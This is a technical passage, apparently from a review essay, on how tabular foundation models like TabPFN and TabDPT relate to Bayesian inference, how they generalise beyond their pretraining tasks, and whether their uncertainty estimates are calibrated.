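Nagler proves that, under some conditions on the prior, the exact posterior's forecast also converges to that of the task with the smallest KL divergence from the true process, as in the earlier example of a fair coin and a prior without one. Kobialka and colleagues add that this task may not be the best one for predicting labels, because the divergence also covers the features. If task A predicts the labels perfectly but misfits the features by 2 nats per row, and task B fits the features perfectly but loses 0.5 nats per row on the labels,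 the posterior converges on B. They prove that the loss in label accuracy can be arbitrarily large when the prior ties features and labeling rules together, as the priors of TabPFN and its main rivals do.

The network and the posterior can give different wrong answers on an unfamiliar task, even with a large context. The theory does not determine which answer is closer to the truth.

Nagler's proofs cover a transformer with one attention layer. He thinks the findings probably transfer to deeper ones, and the simulation supports this for the first TabPFN. If he is right, training on larger contexts should delay the point at which the bias stops falling, but not remove that point. Changing the attention scores could remove it. If the scores grew with the logarithm of the context size, the gap of 3 points at a thousand examples would be 6 points at a million, and the nearby 1% would get 80%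 of the attention instead of 17%.

Another solution, close to Nagler's own fix, is to choose the context separately for each query. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (Shaheen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how TabDPT, a transformer for tables that trains on real data, looks up rows similar to the query and passes those to the network. This makes predictions more local but loses any information that distant rows could have contributed.

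### Pretraining on one table

The main experiment in that paper is a much harder test of Nagler's description. If pretraining only tunes a procedure, a narrow set of pretraining tasks might be enough. Shaheen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on a single real table each. At every step they chose one column at random as the label and some of the others as features, so each choice of label and features was one task. They trained one network only on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with each pixel as a column. That network then predicted Californian house prices well from labeled examples in its context.

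They repeated this with 88 tables and tested every network on 107 other datasets, 72 for classification and 35 for regression. The table below shows some of the classification results. AUC is the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Pretraining table | Rows | Columns | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleges | 7,063 | 45 | 0.918 |
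| Cardiotocography | 2,126 | 36 | 0.914 |
| Poker hands | 1,025,009 | 11 | 0.777 |
| IMDB drama | 120,919 | 1,002 | 0.684 |
| Parity | 1,124 | 11 | 0.444 |

The network trained on the table of colleges performed nearly as well as a random forest, a standard method that fits hundreds of decision trees to each new dataset. Pretraining tables that worked well for one test dataset usually worked well for the others, and networks did no better on datasets from the same field as their pretraining table than on other datasets.

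Shaheen and colleagues modelled a network's average score using simple properties of its pretraining table, and found that the number of columns was by far the most important property, while the number of rows was close to irrelevant. Their model explained about two-thirds of the variation in scores, but that estimate comes from about 18 held-out tables out of 88, and the IMDB table is a clear exception. A direct test also suggested that columns matter more. When they removed about 70% of the columns from the table of colleges, performance dropped to the level of a linear model, but when they removed a similar share of the rows, it stayed near that of a random forest.

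They explain this by the number of tasks that one table can provide, which grows quickly with the number of columns. A table with 45 columns allows 45 choices of label and $2^{44}$ sets of features for each, or about 800 trillion tasks. To separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the number of columns, they kept several tables unchanged and limited how many combinations of label and features the network could train on. The AUC was barely above 0.5 with 5 tasks and rose to good values with tens of thousands. This resembles the effect of M in the regression experiments, except that the test tasks come from different tables.

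Training on 1,732 tables together showed the same pattern. Keeping only the 607 tables with at least 30 features made the network worse, even though these tables are better individually. Adding a weak table to a strong one did no harm. For example, the table of colleges combined with one that scored 0.814 alone gave 0.919.

These experiments switched off TabDPT's search for similar rows during pretraining but left it on at test time. On datasets larger than the context, this nearest-neighbor step outside the network therefore contributed to the results, which weakens the conclusion about the network itself. The search can't account for most of the performance, because a network trained on the parity table used the same search and scored below chance.

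### Retrieving and aggregating

Shaheen and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to compare rows. It finds the context examples most relevant to the query and combines their labels, much as a nearest-neighbor method does, but with a learned measure of similarity. This procedure could transfer from pixel data to housing data because it stores nothing about either. They support this conclusion with three experiments.

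In one test, the queries were exact copies of context rows, so the right label was always available to copy. Across the 88 networks, AUC on this test correlated at 0.89 with AUC on ordinary queries. Almost any account would predict this, including theirs. A random forest also does well on rows it was fitted to, and so does an exact posterior when the labels contain little noise. The result mainly shows that networks that can't use their context fail both tests.

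A change to the architecture gives more specific evidence. Attention normally computes a "query" vector for one row and a "key" vector for another, with separate weight matrices, and scores the pair by their inner product. Shaheen and colleagues forced the two matrices to be equal. The vectors have a fixed length in their networks, so the score becomes

$$q_i^\top q_j = \text{constant} - \tfrac12\lVert q_i - q_j\rVert^2,$$

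and the softmax turns it into a weight that falls off like a bell curve with the distance between the rows. On three tables that were poor for pretraining, this raised the AUC by 0.109 on average. On three good tables it changed the AUC by −0.003, and on the full corpus by 0.0001. A network limited to symmetric comparisons thus loses nothing, and it gains when the table is too poor to teach a good comparison.

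The constraint leaves the rest of each layer unrestricted, and twelve layers in sequence can compute far more than a weighted average of nearby labels. Plain nearest neighbors came last of 29 methods in the benchmark comparison that Shaheen and colleagues report, well behind a linear model. The similarity and aggregation the network learns must therefore differ a lot from those in plain nearest neighbors.

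They also compared attention maps from 52 networks, each trained on its own table, on two datasets that none of them had trained on. For each query, they ranked the context rows by the attention they received and correlated the rankings between pairs of networks. The average correlation was 0.50 for two strong networks, 0.34 for a strong and a weak one, and 0.29 for two weak ones. The difference was largest in the later layers. Strong networks seem to learn similar ways of weighting the context. But each network appears in 51 pairs, so the correlations are not independent, and similar attention rankings don't show what the networks do with the rows they attend to.

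More importantly, retrieval and Bayesian inference are not rivals in the way the argument assumes. For a Gaussian process, the exact posterior mean at a query is

$$\hat y(x) = k(x)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, y,$$

where $k(x)$ contains the similarities between the query and each context example, $K$ contains the similarities among the examples, and $y$ contains their labels. This is a weighted sum of labels with weights that come from a symmetric measure of similarity. A network that computed it would be retrieving and aggregating, and it would also be exactly Bayesian. Attention maps and shared matrices are evidence about how the network calculates. The Bayesian account concerns which function it calculates.

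### The Bayesian reply

Shaheen and colleagues raise a separate objection, which concerns the function. They read the Bayesian account as requiring the prior to cover the test tasks, and a prior built from tables of digits does not cover predicting house prices.

A defender of this view can answer that the prior is much broader than "one table" suggests. The 800 trillion combinations from the table of colleges include steep and flat relationships, thresholds, interactions, and labels that are mostly noise. The tables that transfer worst are mostly artificial, with a single built-in rule. In the parity table, for example, the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Tasks like these would make a poor prior for real data.

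The network's built-in symmetries broaden the prior further. Its predictions don't depend on the order of the context rows, and the training setup rescales each column to mean 0 and variance 1. After rescaling, a line of slope 3 and a line of slope 0.5 differ only in how much noise they have relative to the signal, so training on one in effect trains the network on lines in many different units.

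This reply explains why transfer depends on the number of tasks, and it helps explain the transfer from pixels to houses. But the network's forecasts for houses still cannot come from the literal posterior. The pretraining program only samples rows of one table, so a context of houses has probability zero under it and no exact forecast exists. A defender has to assume that the network treats the table's relationships as a sample from some smoother, wider family. The move from dMMSE to ridge regression is the same step on a smaller scale, but there the wider family has a formula. Unless someone specifies the family in advance, a defender can choose it afterward to fit whatever the network does.

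Shaheen and colleagues also cite evidence that the predictions of these models can't come from a single joint distribution. Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, obtained the same forecast from each model in two ways. On a table of wines, for example, they first predicted a wine's quality with the color column removed. They then restored the column, predicted the wine's quality as a red and as a white, and averaged the two predictions, weighted by the predicted probability of each color. For TabPFN-3, the largest difference between the first forecast and this average in the probability of any event was 0.02 on average and 0.66 for the worst wine. Every model they tested gave inconsistent forecasts on every dataset.

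These contradictions prove that the models' predictions differ from the true distribution, as Klötergens and colleagues claim. The predictions could still match a Bayesian posterior, because the two forecasts use different contexts. Even exact Bayesian inference can fail the same test. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks with binary columns $a$ and $b$. In task 1, $a$ is a fair coin and $b$ is always 1. In task 2, $a$ is always 1 and $b$ is a fair coin. The context is a single row with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. With both columns present, only task 2 is possible, so $a$ is certain to be 1 in a new row, whatever the value of $b$. Without column $b$, task 1 has a posterior probability of one-third, and the probability that $a$ is 1 falls to about 0.83.

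If the prior contains the true task, the posterior should have nearly converged with a large context, so a gap of 0.66 is harder to attribute to limited data. The gap could come from approximation error or from a task that the prior lacks.

In a related test, researchers add a model's own samples to its context and check whether its forecasts stay the same on average. This test has a similar weakness. Kobialka and colleagues calculated that even an exact posterior forecast can fail it when the prior ties features to labeling rules.

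Shaheen and colleagues concede that they can't exclude mechanisms other than retrieval, and that networks with broader pretraining may carry out approximate Bayesian inference. Their study used only real tables and an architecture that treats each row as one unit, so the findings may not apply to networks trained on synthetic data, including TabPFN.

### Where the descriptions disagree

On data that is common in pretraining, training pushes the network toward the posterior, so both descriptions predict the same output. An experiment that separates them needs a prior with a known posterior and a dataset far outside that prior. A convenient case is the line of slope 3 with a prior that contains only slopes between −1 and 1. Suppose the context has many examples with features between −1 and 1, and the experimenter turns off the rescaling that would hide the difference in slope. The two descriptions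 then predict approximately the following.

| Query | Exact posterior | Average of nearest examples | Line fitted to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $x = 2$ | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A query inside the range of the context can distinguish the posterior from a general procedure, but only a query beyond the examples can show which procedure the network has learned. Müller and colleagues saw a fallback to nearest neighbors on unlikely datasets, which favors the middle column, at least for step functions.

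The same design would work for single-table pretraining. An experimenter could generate a table in which every column is a linear function of the others with limited slopes, pretrain a network on it, and test it on steeper lines. If its predictions at $x = 2$ were near 2, the narrow table would have acted as a prior. Predictions near 3 would support retrieval in the sense of Shaheen and colleagues, and predictions near 6 would mean the network had learned to fit lines in general.

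## How far outside the training tasks good predictions reach

Most tests of how far a regression transformer's accuracy extends use a design that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues introduced in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). They trained a network on linear functions of 20 features, and it predicted the values of new ones about as well as least squares. Its scaled squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples, which are enough for least squares to recover the function exactly, and 0.0006 after 40. Later studies tested such networks on other kinds of function and on linear functions from a region excluded from pretraining.

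### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used linear tasks with ten coefficients and scaled every task vector to length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. They drew the pretraining vectors only from a cap, the set of all points on the sphere within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed center. A 90° cap is half the sphere and a 180° cap is all of it. They trained one ten-layer network for each of 12 angles, with 50 examples per context, and tested each network on bands of the sphere at increasing distance from the center.

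Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° predicted well inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upward, they predicted about equally well everywhere, even at 175° from the cap's center, almost directly opposite it. The transition came at about 135° when the labels had noise of variance 0.25, and also at about 135° in a classification version. For small nonlinear functions, it came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the parameters were drawn.

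The exact posterior cannot follow the network there. Every vector in the cap has a component of at least $\cos\phi$ along the center. The posterior mean $\hat w$ is a weighted average of such vectors, so its component is at least $\cos\phi$ too. For a true task $w^*$ at an angle $\delta$ outside the cap,

$$\lVert \hat w - w^* \rVert^2 \;\ge\; (\cos\phi - \cos\delta)^2 .$$

The left side is the expected squared error beyond the label noise. Goddard and colleagues place the posterior mean on the cap itself. This is too strict, because an average of points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. The bound above holds in either case.

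| Cap angle | Share of the sphere | Lowest possible posterior error at 175° |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.75% | 2.90 |
| 90° | 50% | 0.99 |
| 120° | 94.1% | 0.25 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.08 |

Goddard and colleagues report that networks beat the exact Bayesian estimator at 175°, and that caps as narrow as 45° gave some success outside the cap. For narrow caps, the Bayesian estimator is easy to beat outside the cap. A predictor that ignored the context and always answered 0 would have an error of 1, well below 2.90, the lowest error the posterior can achieve. Beating the estimator near the transition is more meaningful, because at 120° always answering 0 would give a larger error than the posterior's lower bound.

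Strictly, the comparison needs label noise, because without it ten examples determine the task vector, and a context from outside the cap has zero density under the prior. Goddard and colleagues compare against the vector in the cap closest to the true one, which is roughly the limit of the posterior mean as the noise shrinks.

### What a wide cap leaves out

Good predictions reach less far than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, the density of angles from any fixed center is proportional to $\sin^8$, so nearly all of the sphere lies around 90°. A 120° cap therefore leaves out only 6% of the possible tasks, and a 135° cap less than 1%. The networks that failed to predict well on the rest of the sphere were those trained on a small part of it, such as the 0.75% in a 45° cap.

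The missing share can't be the whole explanation, however. The transition stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of dimensions, even though the share of the sphere that a 120° cap leaves out changes with dimension and is a quarter in three dimensions. The range of components along the cap's center doesn't change. At 120°, it runs from −0.5 to 1 in any number of dimensions, and a task at the opposite pole has a component of −1. In every direction at right angles to the center, the cap contains positive and negative components equally. The network therefore has to extrapolate by a factor of two in one direction, which is a modest extension.

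Specializing to the cap also lowers the training loss only slightly. Without label noise, least squares predicts the last 40 of the 50 labels in each context perfectly, whatever the cap, so knowing the cap helps only with the first ten. A network that learned least squares would do nearly as well on its training tasks and would also predict well on tasks from the rest of the sphere. In the experiments with a short list of tasks, by contrast, memorizing the list gives a lower loss even late in the context when the labels are noisy.

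When the cap is narrow, the network has little to gain from using the context. If the cap is 15° wide, for example, always answering with its center gives an error of at most 0.07. Goddard and colleagues found that, with a 45° cap, the network at first used only the features' component along the center and later learned to use the other directions. With the narrowest cap, the trained network was still less accurate than least squares on long contexts.

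In the theory of linear attention, the trained network depends on its training tasks mainly through the matrix $R$, the average of $ww^\top$. Because $ww^\top$ is the same for $w$ and $-w$, half a sphere and a whole sphere give the same $R$. A linear network trained on a 90° cap should therefore predict almost as well on the missing half as on the half it was trained on. The deeper softmax networks needed a wider cap, perhaps because they can represent a one-sided prior, which the linear network mostly can't.

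By the same formula, training on tasks confined to a few directions should transfer badly to tasks in the remaining ones. Goddard and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on task vectors orthogonal to those in training. This failure is compatible with the result for narrow caps, because even a narrow cap contains some variation in every direction.

### Length, number of tasks and depth

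Goddard and colleagues also changed the length of the test vectors. Networks trained on caps of at least 45° predicted well for vectors shorter than 1, although every training vector had length 1. The researchers don't claim the same for longer vectors, which correspond to the line of slope 3 in the earlier examples. Exact least squares would handle both, because doubling all the labels doubles its prediction. If the networks succeed only on shorter vectors, they have learned something close to least squares only within a limited range of labels.

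Cap angle and the number of pretraining tasks (M) varied across 480 networks, with M ranging from 4 to 2,048. When M was small, networks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With more tasks, they succeeded inside a narrow cap but not outside it. They succeeded everywhere when M was large and the cap was wide. The cap angle at which networks began to succeed on tasks at 175° depended on M. Depth made no difference, since this transition came near 120° in networks with two, three and ten layers.

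In these experiments 2,048 tasks were enough, far fewer than the task-count threshold in the 2023 regression experiments. Training also used only about 7 million sequences instead of 128 million, so the networks had less opportunity to memorize. With 2,048 vectors spread over the whole sphere, a new task is typically about 30° from the nearest training task. A task 175° from the center of a 120° cap is at least 55° from any task in the cap, which is less than twice that typical distance.

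### From lines to curves

Training on more linear tasks doesn't improve predictions on nonlinear functions. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained separate GPT-2-style networks on three kinds of function with 20 features: linear functions, quadratic functions (a weighted sum of the squared features) and small neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Each network reached almost zero error on new functions of the kind it was trained on.

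On another kind of task, Wang and colleagues used gradient descent to find the function in each network's training class that best fit the context, and the network's error approached that function's error. The error of the networks trained on linear and quadratic functions also spiked at exactly 20 examples. Least squares has the same spike, because a linear function of 20 features can pass through any 20 points, but often only with very large coefficients that cause large errors on other points.

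The network trained on linear functions kept fitting linear functions. This doesn't help on quadratic data, because the features are symmetric around zero. A feature and its square are therefore uncorrelated, and the best linear fit is flat. When ReLU networks generate the labels, a linear fit can account for half of the mean squared label, because a ReLU unit's output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value.

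Wang and colleagues then increased the number of linear training tasks to $2^{20}$ (about a million), well past the task-count threshold, and found no improvement on quadratic or ReLU tasks. Linear tasks contain no information about curves, so adding more of them only determines more precisely how to fit a linear function. The result is compatible with the 2023 finding that diverse tasks lead to non-Bayesian generalization, although Wang and colleagues present it as a refutation. The 2023 networks approached ridge regression, which would fail on quadratic data in the same way.

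The experiment also can't show whether the network approximates a Bayesian posterior or uses a general learning procedure. Under a Gaussian prior over linear functions, exact posterior inference and a learned line-fitting procedure would both fit a line to any data. Wang and colleagues suggest a Bayesian reading, in which the network can give weight only to tasks from pretraining.

In another of their experiments, the network had to compute a linear function and then match the result to an arbitrary label vector, which differed from context to context. Only the network trained on the widest range of label vectors also predicted well with vectors it had never encountered. It could find an example in the context with the same computed value and copy its label, which works for any vector. When the underlying function was quadratic, training on a wider range of label vectors did not help, even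 though the correct label appeared in the context.

### Choosing between functions and combining them

If a prior contains several kinds of function, a new task could combine them. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained networks on mixtures of function kinds and found that the networks chose well between the kinds. One mixture contained two kinds of linear function of 20 features, one with all coefficients nonzero and the other with only two nonzero. The network trained on this mixture predicted each kind about as accurately as a network trained on that kind alone.

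When the true function had about four nonzero coefficients, the network's predictions fell between those of the two specialized networks. Exact posterior averaging would also blend the two, but only for the first few examples. Because the labels had no noise, three examples would be enough to rule out every function with two nonzero coefficients, leaving only the dense functions in the posterior. The trained network continued to blend the two after that point.

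Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a network on two clearly different kinds of function, straight lines and cosine waves of one feature, then gave it points from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one of the two dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially. They also tested waves of increasingly rare frequency. Predictions remained good for frequencies that were uncommon in training, but broke down at frequencies so extreme that at most about 100 of the billion training sequences contained anything like them.

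Differences between the priors matter when comparing this result with the sloping wave that Müller, Hollmann and Hutter obtained from a prior of separate lines and waves, which it seems to contradict. The waves in their experiment had a fixed frequency and a height only twice the label noise, so a short context left both a line and a wave plausible. If a candidate function misses each label by 0.1, each example lowers its log-likelihood by half a nat when the noise is 0.1 and by 50 nats when the noise is 0.01. Without noise, a few points from the sum of a line and a wave exclude every line and every wave, so the exact posterior gives no prediction.

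Yadlowsky and colleagues report similar results with label noise but don't say how much they added, so noise may not explain the whole difference. Their waves also varied in frequency and height, so many more wrong functions nearly fit a short context. Repeating their experiment at several noise levels and comparing the network's predictions with the exact posterior would show how much of the failure exact Bayesian inference would also produce. For now, the sloping wave is evidence that a network can blend known functions while the context is ambiguous, but only weak evidence that it can learn new sums of them from clear data.

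Wang and colleagues tested a related sum in 20 dimensions. A network trained on linear, quadratic and ReLU functions did no better on linear-plus-quadratic functions than the network trained on ReLU functions alone, even though it had seen both parts of the sum in training. The mixed network also matched the best specialized one on three other new kinds of function. They support this with a theorem that, for clustered linear tasks, a cluster gains weight if it fits the context better and its features match at least as well. As written, the theorem assumes that every eigenvalue of a rank-one matrix is at least 1, which is impossible with more than one feature, but the general tendency follows from Bayes' rule anyway.

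More recent tests of combination use discrete operations instead of regression. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences of string operations and tested them on new sequences. Networks trained only on final outputs succeeded on one new sequence, but several training sequences computed the same function, returning the most frequent vowel. The networks failed on two other new sequences, which belonged to a different group of equivalent sequences.

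Networks can handle new combinations of tasks better when their pretraining contexts first show the component tasks. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (Lee, Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that nests one modular exponential inside another. It compares networks trained directly on the nested task with networks whose contexts first contained examples of the single exponentials. The networks that saw the single exponentials first could handle unseen combinations with no examples of the combined task. This suggests that a PFN's prior should generate combinations, or at least contexts that teach the network to combine, because including the components separately may not be enough.

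### A prior that comes close to every task

Developers can also try to build a prior with no relevant gaps. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, prove that this is possible for a classic statistical problem. Suppose an insurer knows how many accidents each of $n$ drivers had last year and wants to estimate each driver's underlying accident rate. The counts follow Poisson distributions, the standard model for random counts. The rates lie between 0 and a known maximum $A$ and come from an unknown distribution $G$. Each possible $G$ defines a task, so the prior is a distribution over distributions.

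If $G$ were known, the best estimate for a driver with $x$ accidents would be

$$\theta_G(x) = (x+1)\,\frac{f_G(x+1)}{f_G(x)},$$

where $f_G(x)$ is the share of drivers expected to have $x$ accidents. If 80% of drivers have none and 16% have one, the estimate for a driver with no accidents is 0.16/0.80, or 0.2 accidents a year. The formula involves $G$ only through the distribution of counts. Two different distributions of rates that produce nearly the same counts therefore lead to nearly the same estimates.

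The pretraining program is simple. It picks $k$ rates at random between 0 and $A$, gives them random weights, draws each driver's rate from this short list and generates the counts. The theorem lets $k$ grow slowly with $n$, in proportion to $\log n/\log\log n$, and the main experiment used $k = 10$. The program never generates a smooth distribution of rates, so a smooth $G$ lies outside the prior's support over tasks. Even so, for any $G$ between 0 and $A$, the exact Bayesian estimate has an expected squared error that exceeds the best possible one by at most

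$$C\,\frac{\log^3 n}{n(\log\log n)^2},$$

where $C$ depends on $A$ and on the constant that sets $k$. No method can improve on this bound in the worst case by more than a factor of about $\log n$.

The proof requires the prior to put enough weight near every possible task, where nearness is measured by the counts the tasks produce. If tasks within a distance $r$ of the truth have a total prior weight of at least $e^{-nr^2}$, the evidence from $n$ examples is enough to overcome that small weight, and the posterior concentrates near the truth. Here the nearest task can come arbitrarily close to the truth as $k$ grows, whereas in the earlier example with two coins it stayed a fixed distance from the fair coin, and more data could not help.

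This guarantee covers gaps between the pretraining tasks, but not tasks outside the prior's range. If some drivers had rates above $A$, their estimates still could not exceed $A$, for the same reason that the posterior mean can't leave the cap's side of the sphere. Cannella and colleagues extend the result to observations with Gaussian noise, and to rates with a thin upper tail, though the latter requires widening the range of rates used in pretraining. All of these cases are much simpler than a table with dozens of related columns, where a prior would have to put enough weight near a far larger set of tasks.

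The theorem also concerns the exact posterior, not the trained network. Cannella and colleagues assume that the network approximates this posterior well, and they check this on priors with 2, 5 or 10 tasks, for which they can compute the posterior exactly. The network stayed close to the exact posterior even on data for which the posterior's predictions were poor. They also give a number of training datasets that would be enough for an idealized learner that minimizes the training error. This number grows faster than any power of $n$, and for 512 drivers it would be about 1.7 billion if the unspecified constant in the exponent were 1.

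The network trained on this simple prior beat a strong classical method on contexts of 512 counts. The test distributions came from two other generators, so the experiment directly tests the universality claim, although two generators can't represent every possible $G$.

### Contexts longer than those in training

The same work explains what happens when a network trained on contexts of $n$ examples receives more than $n$. Its transformer has no positional encodings or causal mask, and softmax attention averages over the context. The output for each driver therefore depends on that driver's count and on the share of drivers with each count, but not on the total number of drivers. The same property kept the original PFN from counting identical coin tosses.

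Given $n_{\text{test}}$ examples, such a network treats their shares as if they came from only $n$. This amounts to raising the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power below 1:

$$p_\alpha(G \mid X) \;\propto\; p(G)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n_{\text{test}}} f_G(X_i)\Big)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n_{\text{test}}}.$$

Statisticians call the result a fractional posterior. A network trained on 512 examples and given 5,120 would weight each as a tenth of an example. The shares become more accurate with more data, so the estimates can still improve. But the prior keeps the influence it had at length $n$, and the bound on the excess error levels off at roughly $1/n$ instead of falling to $1/n_{\text{test}}$. Cannella and colleagues compared trained networks with fractional posteriors for many values of $\alpha$, using a prior with two tasks. The closest match was at about $\alpha = n/n_{\text{test}}$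 each time.

Discounting the data makes predictions worse when the prior is adequate, but it can improve them when the prior is wrong. In the earlier two-coin example, the exact forecast moved from about 0.50 after 10 tosses to 0.60 after 100. A network of this kind that matched the posterior at 10 tosses would still predict 0.50 after 100, which is correct for a fair coin. One that matched it at 40 tosses would keep predicting 0.58 after any number of further tosses.

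## Whether stated uncertainty can be trusted outside the prior

A PFN outputs a distribution for each query, so a wide distribution can alert users that a prediction may be poor. Accuracy, the subject of the previous section, doesn't show whether a wrong prediction came with a wide distribution or a misleadingly narrow one.

### Calibration and coverage

Probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. Among queries for which a network gives label 1 a probability of 0.8, 80% should have label 1. For numerical labels, the usual check is coverage, the share of true labels that fall inside the network's intervals. Its 95% intervals should contain 95% of the true labels. Lower coverage means the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place, and higher coverage means they are wider than necessary.

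In the earlier example, the data came from a line of slope 3, while the prior allowed only slopes between −1 and 1. The noise had a known standard deviation of 0.5. After 20 rows, the exact posterior had a mean slope of about 0.99, and its 95% intervals performed as follows.

| Query | True labels center on | 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0 | −0.98 to 0.98 | 95% |
| $x = 1$ | 3 | 0.01 to 1.97 | 2% |
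| All queries, $x$ standard normal | | | 36% |

A small change to the prior removes most of this overconfidence. Suppose the noise level is also unknown and can take any value. With enough rows, the posterior concentrates on a line of slope 1 with noise of standard deviation 2.06, because the extra noise absorbs the missing slope. The intervals now reach about 4 on either side of the line and cover 95% of the labels over all queries, although they are much too wide at $x = 0$ and miss almost every label at $x = 3$. Whether a posterior is overconfident outside its prior therefore depends on whether the prior includes a task whose noise can account for the misfit.

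### Studies of TabPFN's intervals

Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN-2.5 with Gaussian processes in a single default configuration. They tested them on six mathematical functions with 4 to 40 inputs, using 10 or 40 training rows per input and two noise levels, and on two real datasets. For each setting, they drew 20 training sets and reported medians.

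They report an interval score but no coverage rates. The score is the width of the 95% interval plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the true label falls outside it, so an interval of width 0.4 that misses by 0.1 scores 4.4. If errors are normally distributed and the intervals are correct, the penalty averages 19% of the width. A much smaller share suggests that the intervals are too wide, and a much larger one that they are too narrow. The table shows some of the results in standard deviations of the label, with the test functions at the lower noise level.

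| Problem | Inputs | Rows | Gaussian process, width + penalty | TabPFN-2.5, width + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 10 | 100 | 0.111 + 0.000 | 2.270 + 0.190 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 0.044 + 1.523 | 0.655 + 0.001 |
| Wing Weight | 10 | 400 | 0.026 + 0.007 | 0.082 + 0.000 |
| Ackley | 10 | 100 | 1.297 + 0.271 | 1.787 + 0.100 |
| Ackley | 10 | 400 | 0.881 + 0.192 | 0.791 + 0.202 |
| Elevators (real data) | 18 | 720 | 1.245 + 0.413 | 1.029 + 0.297 |

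On Griewank, TabPFN's typical error was 0.51 standard deviations and the Gaussian process's was 0.01, but TabPFN's intervals were wide enough to contain most of its errors. On Buckling, TabPFN again had the larger error, but the Gaussian process, a classical Bayesian method with a prior that suited the problem badly, was confident and wrong. Its intervals were tiny, and its penalty was 35 times their width. Johnson and colleagues also show that a different prior greatly improves the Gaussian process on two of the other functions.

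TabPFN's intervals on the test functions were mostly too wide by the 19% yardstick. On the two real datasets, the penalty was between 25% and 29% of the width, so either the intervals were somewhat too narrow or the errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution. Nobody can say with confidence which of these functions and datasets lie outside TabPFN's prior, because the prior has no density formula.

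Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TabReliBench*, measured coverage on 81 public regression datasets, each split at random into training and test halves. They compared seven pretrained networks for tables, including four versions of TabPFN, with Bayesian regression trees (BART), a conventional neural network and boosted trees (XGBoost). Overall, the pretrained networks' 90% intervals contained close to 90% of the labels, although those of TabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-3 contained slightly too few. BART's intervals were much wider and contained too many, while XGBoost's contained far too few.

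They then searched half of the test rows for the range of a single feature where coverage was lowest, considering only ranges that contained at least a fifth of the rows, and measured coverage in that range on the other half. The sum of the deviations from 90% overall and in the worst range has a median of 5.6 percentage points for TabPFN-3.5, 6.1 for TabPFN-3, 9.8 for BART and 34.9 for XGBoost. In a table of 1,000 rows, chance alone would produce a total of nearly 5 points, so the true errors of the TabPFN versions may be small.

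*Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports worse coverage in simulations. TabPFN's own intervals covered between 88.2% and 94.5% of the labels across nine examples. Conformal methods, which adjust the intervals using held-out rows, brought coverage to about 95% in every example, but in one this required intervals more than twice as long. Zhao and colleagues found that such adjustments corrected overall coverage but did not reliably correct it in the range where it was worst.

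These results mostly come from randomly splitting the rows of one table into training and test sets, a setting where a network can be well calibrated without handling unfamiliar tasks well. *Uncertainty-Guided Model Selection for Tabular Foundation Models in Biomolecule Efficacy Prediction* (2025) also finds TabPFN well calibrated on measurements of gene-silencing molecules, but it too uses a random split.

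Label noise can also hide an error in the center of the forecast. If the center is wrong by 0.3 standard deviations of the noise, a 95% interval still covers 94% of the labels. A doctor who wants the average outcome for a group of patients would get a wrong number, and the coverage would not reveal the error. In *TabCUQ*, Shi, Liu and Guo (2026) make the more general point that the spread of the forecast does not directly measure the bias from a limited context or how much the prediction would change with another context.

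Resampling the context rows and predicting again is a common way to estimate how much a prediction would change with a different sample, but the evidence conflicts. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that simple resampling gave intervals that were systematically too narrow, whereas Shi and colleagues found that the ordinary bootstrap could greatly overestimate the variation. Shi and colleagues instead added noise to the context labels and repeated the prediction. This improved coverage, with intervals typically about twice as wide as those of an ideal method given the true bias.

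### The martingale test

Another check needs no true labels. A researcher samples a label from the network's forecast, adds it to the context as if it were real, and runs the network again. Under exact Bayesian prediction, the new forecast equals the old one on average, because the old forecast already averages over everything the next example might reveal. A sequence of forecasts with this property is called a martingale.

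Take a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and suppose that four tosses have given three heads. The exact forecast for heads is $(3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3$. If the next toss is a head, the forecast rises to 5/7, and if it is a tail, it falls to 4/7. The expected forecast is

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac47 = \tfrac{14}{21} = \tfrac23.$$

Predictors that exaggerate fail the test. *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2025) points out that TabPFN's software does this slightly by default, because it divides the logits by a temperature of 0.9 before turning them into probabilities. With the exact coin forecasts, this would turn 0.667 into 0.684, and the expected forecast after one more sampled toss would be 0.685. This drift is tiny but can add up over hundreds of steps.

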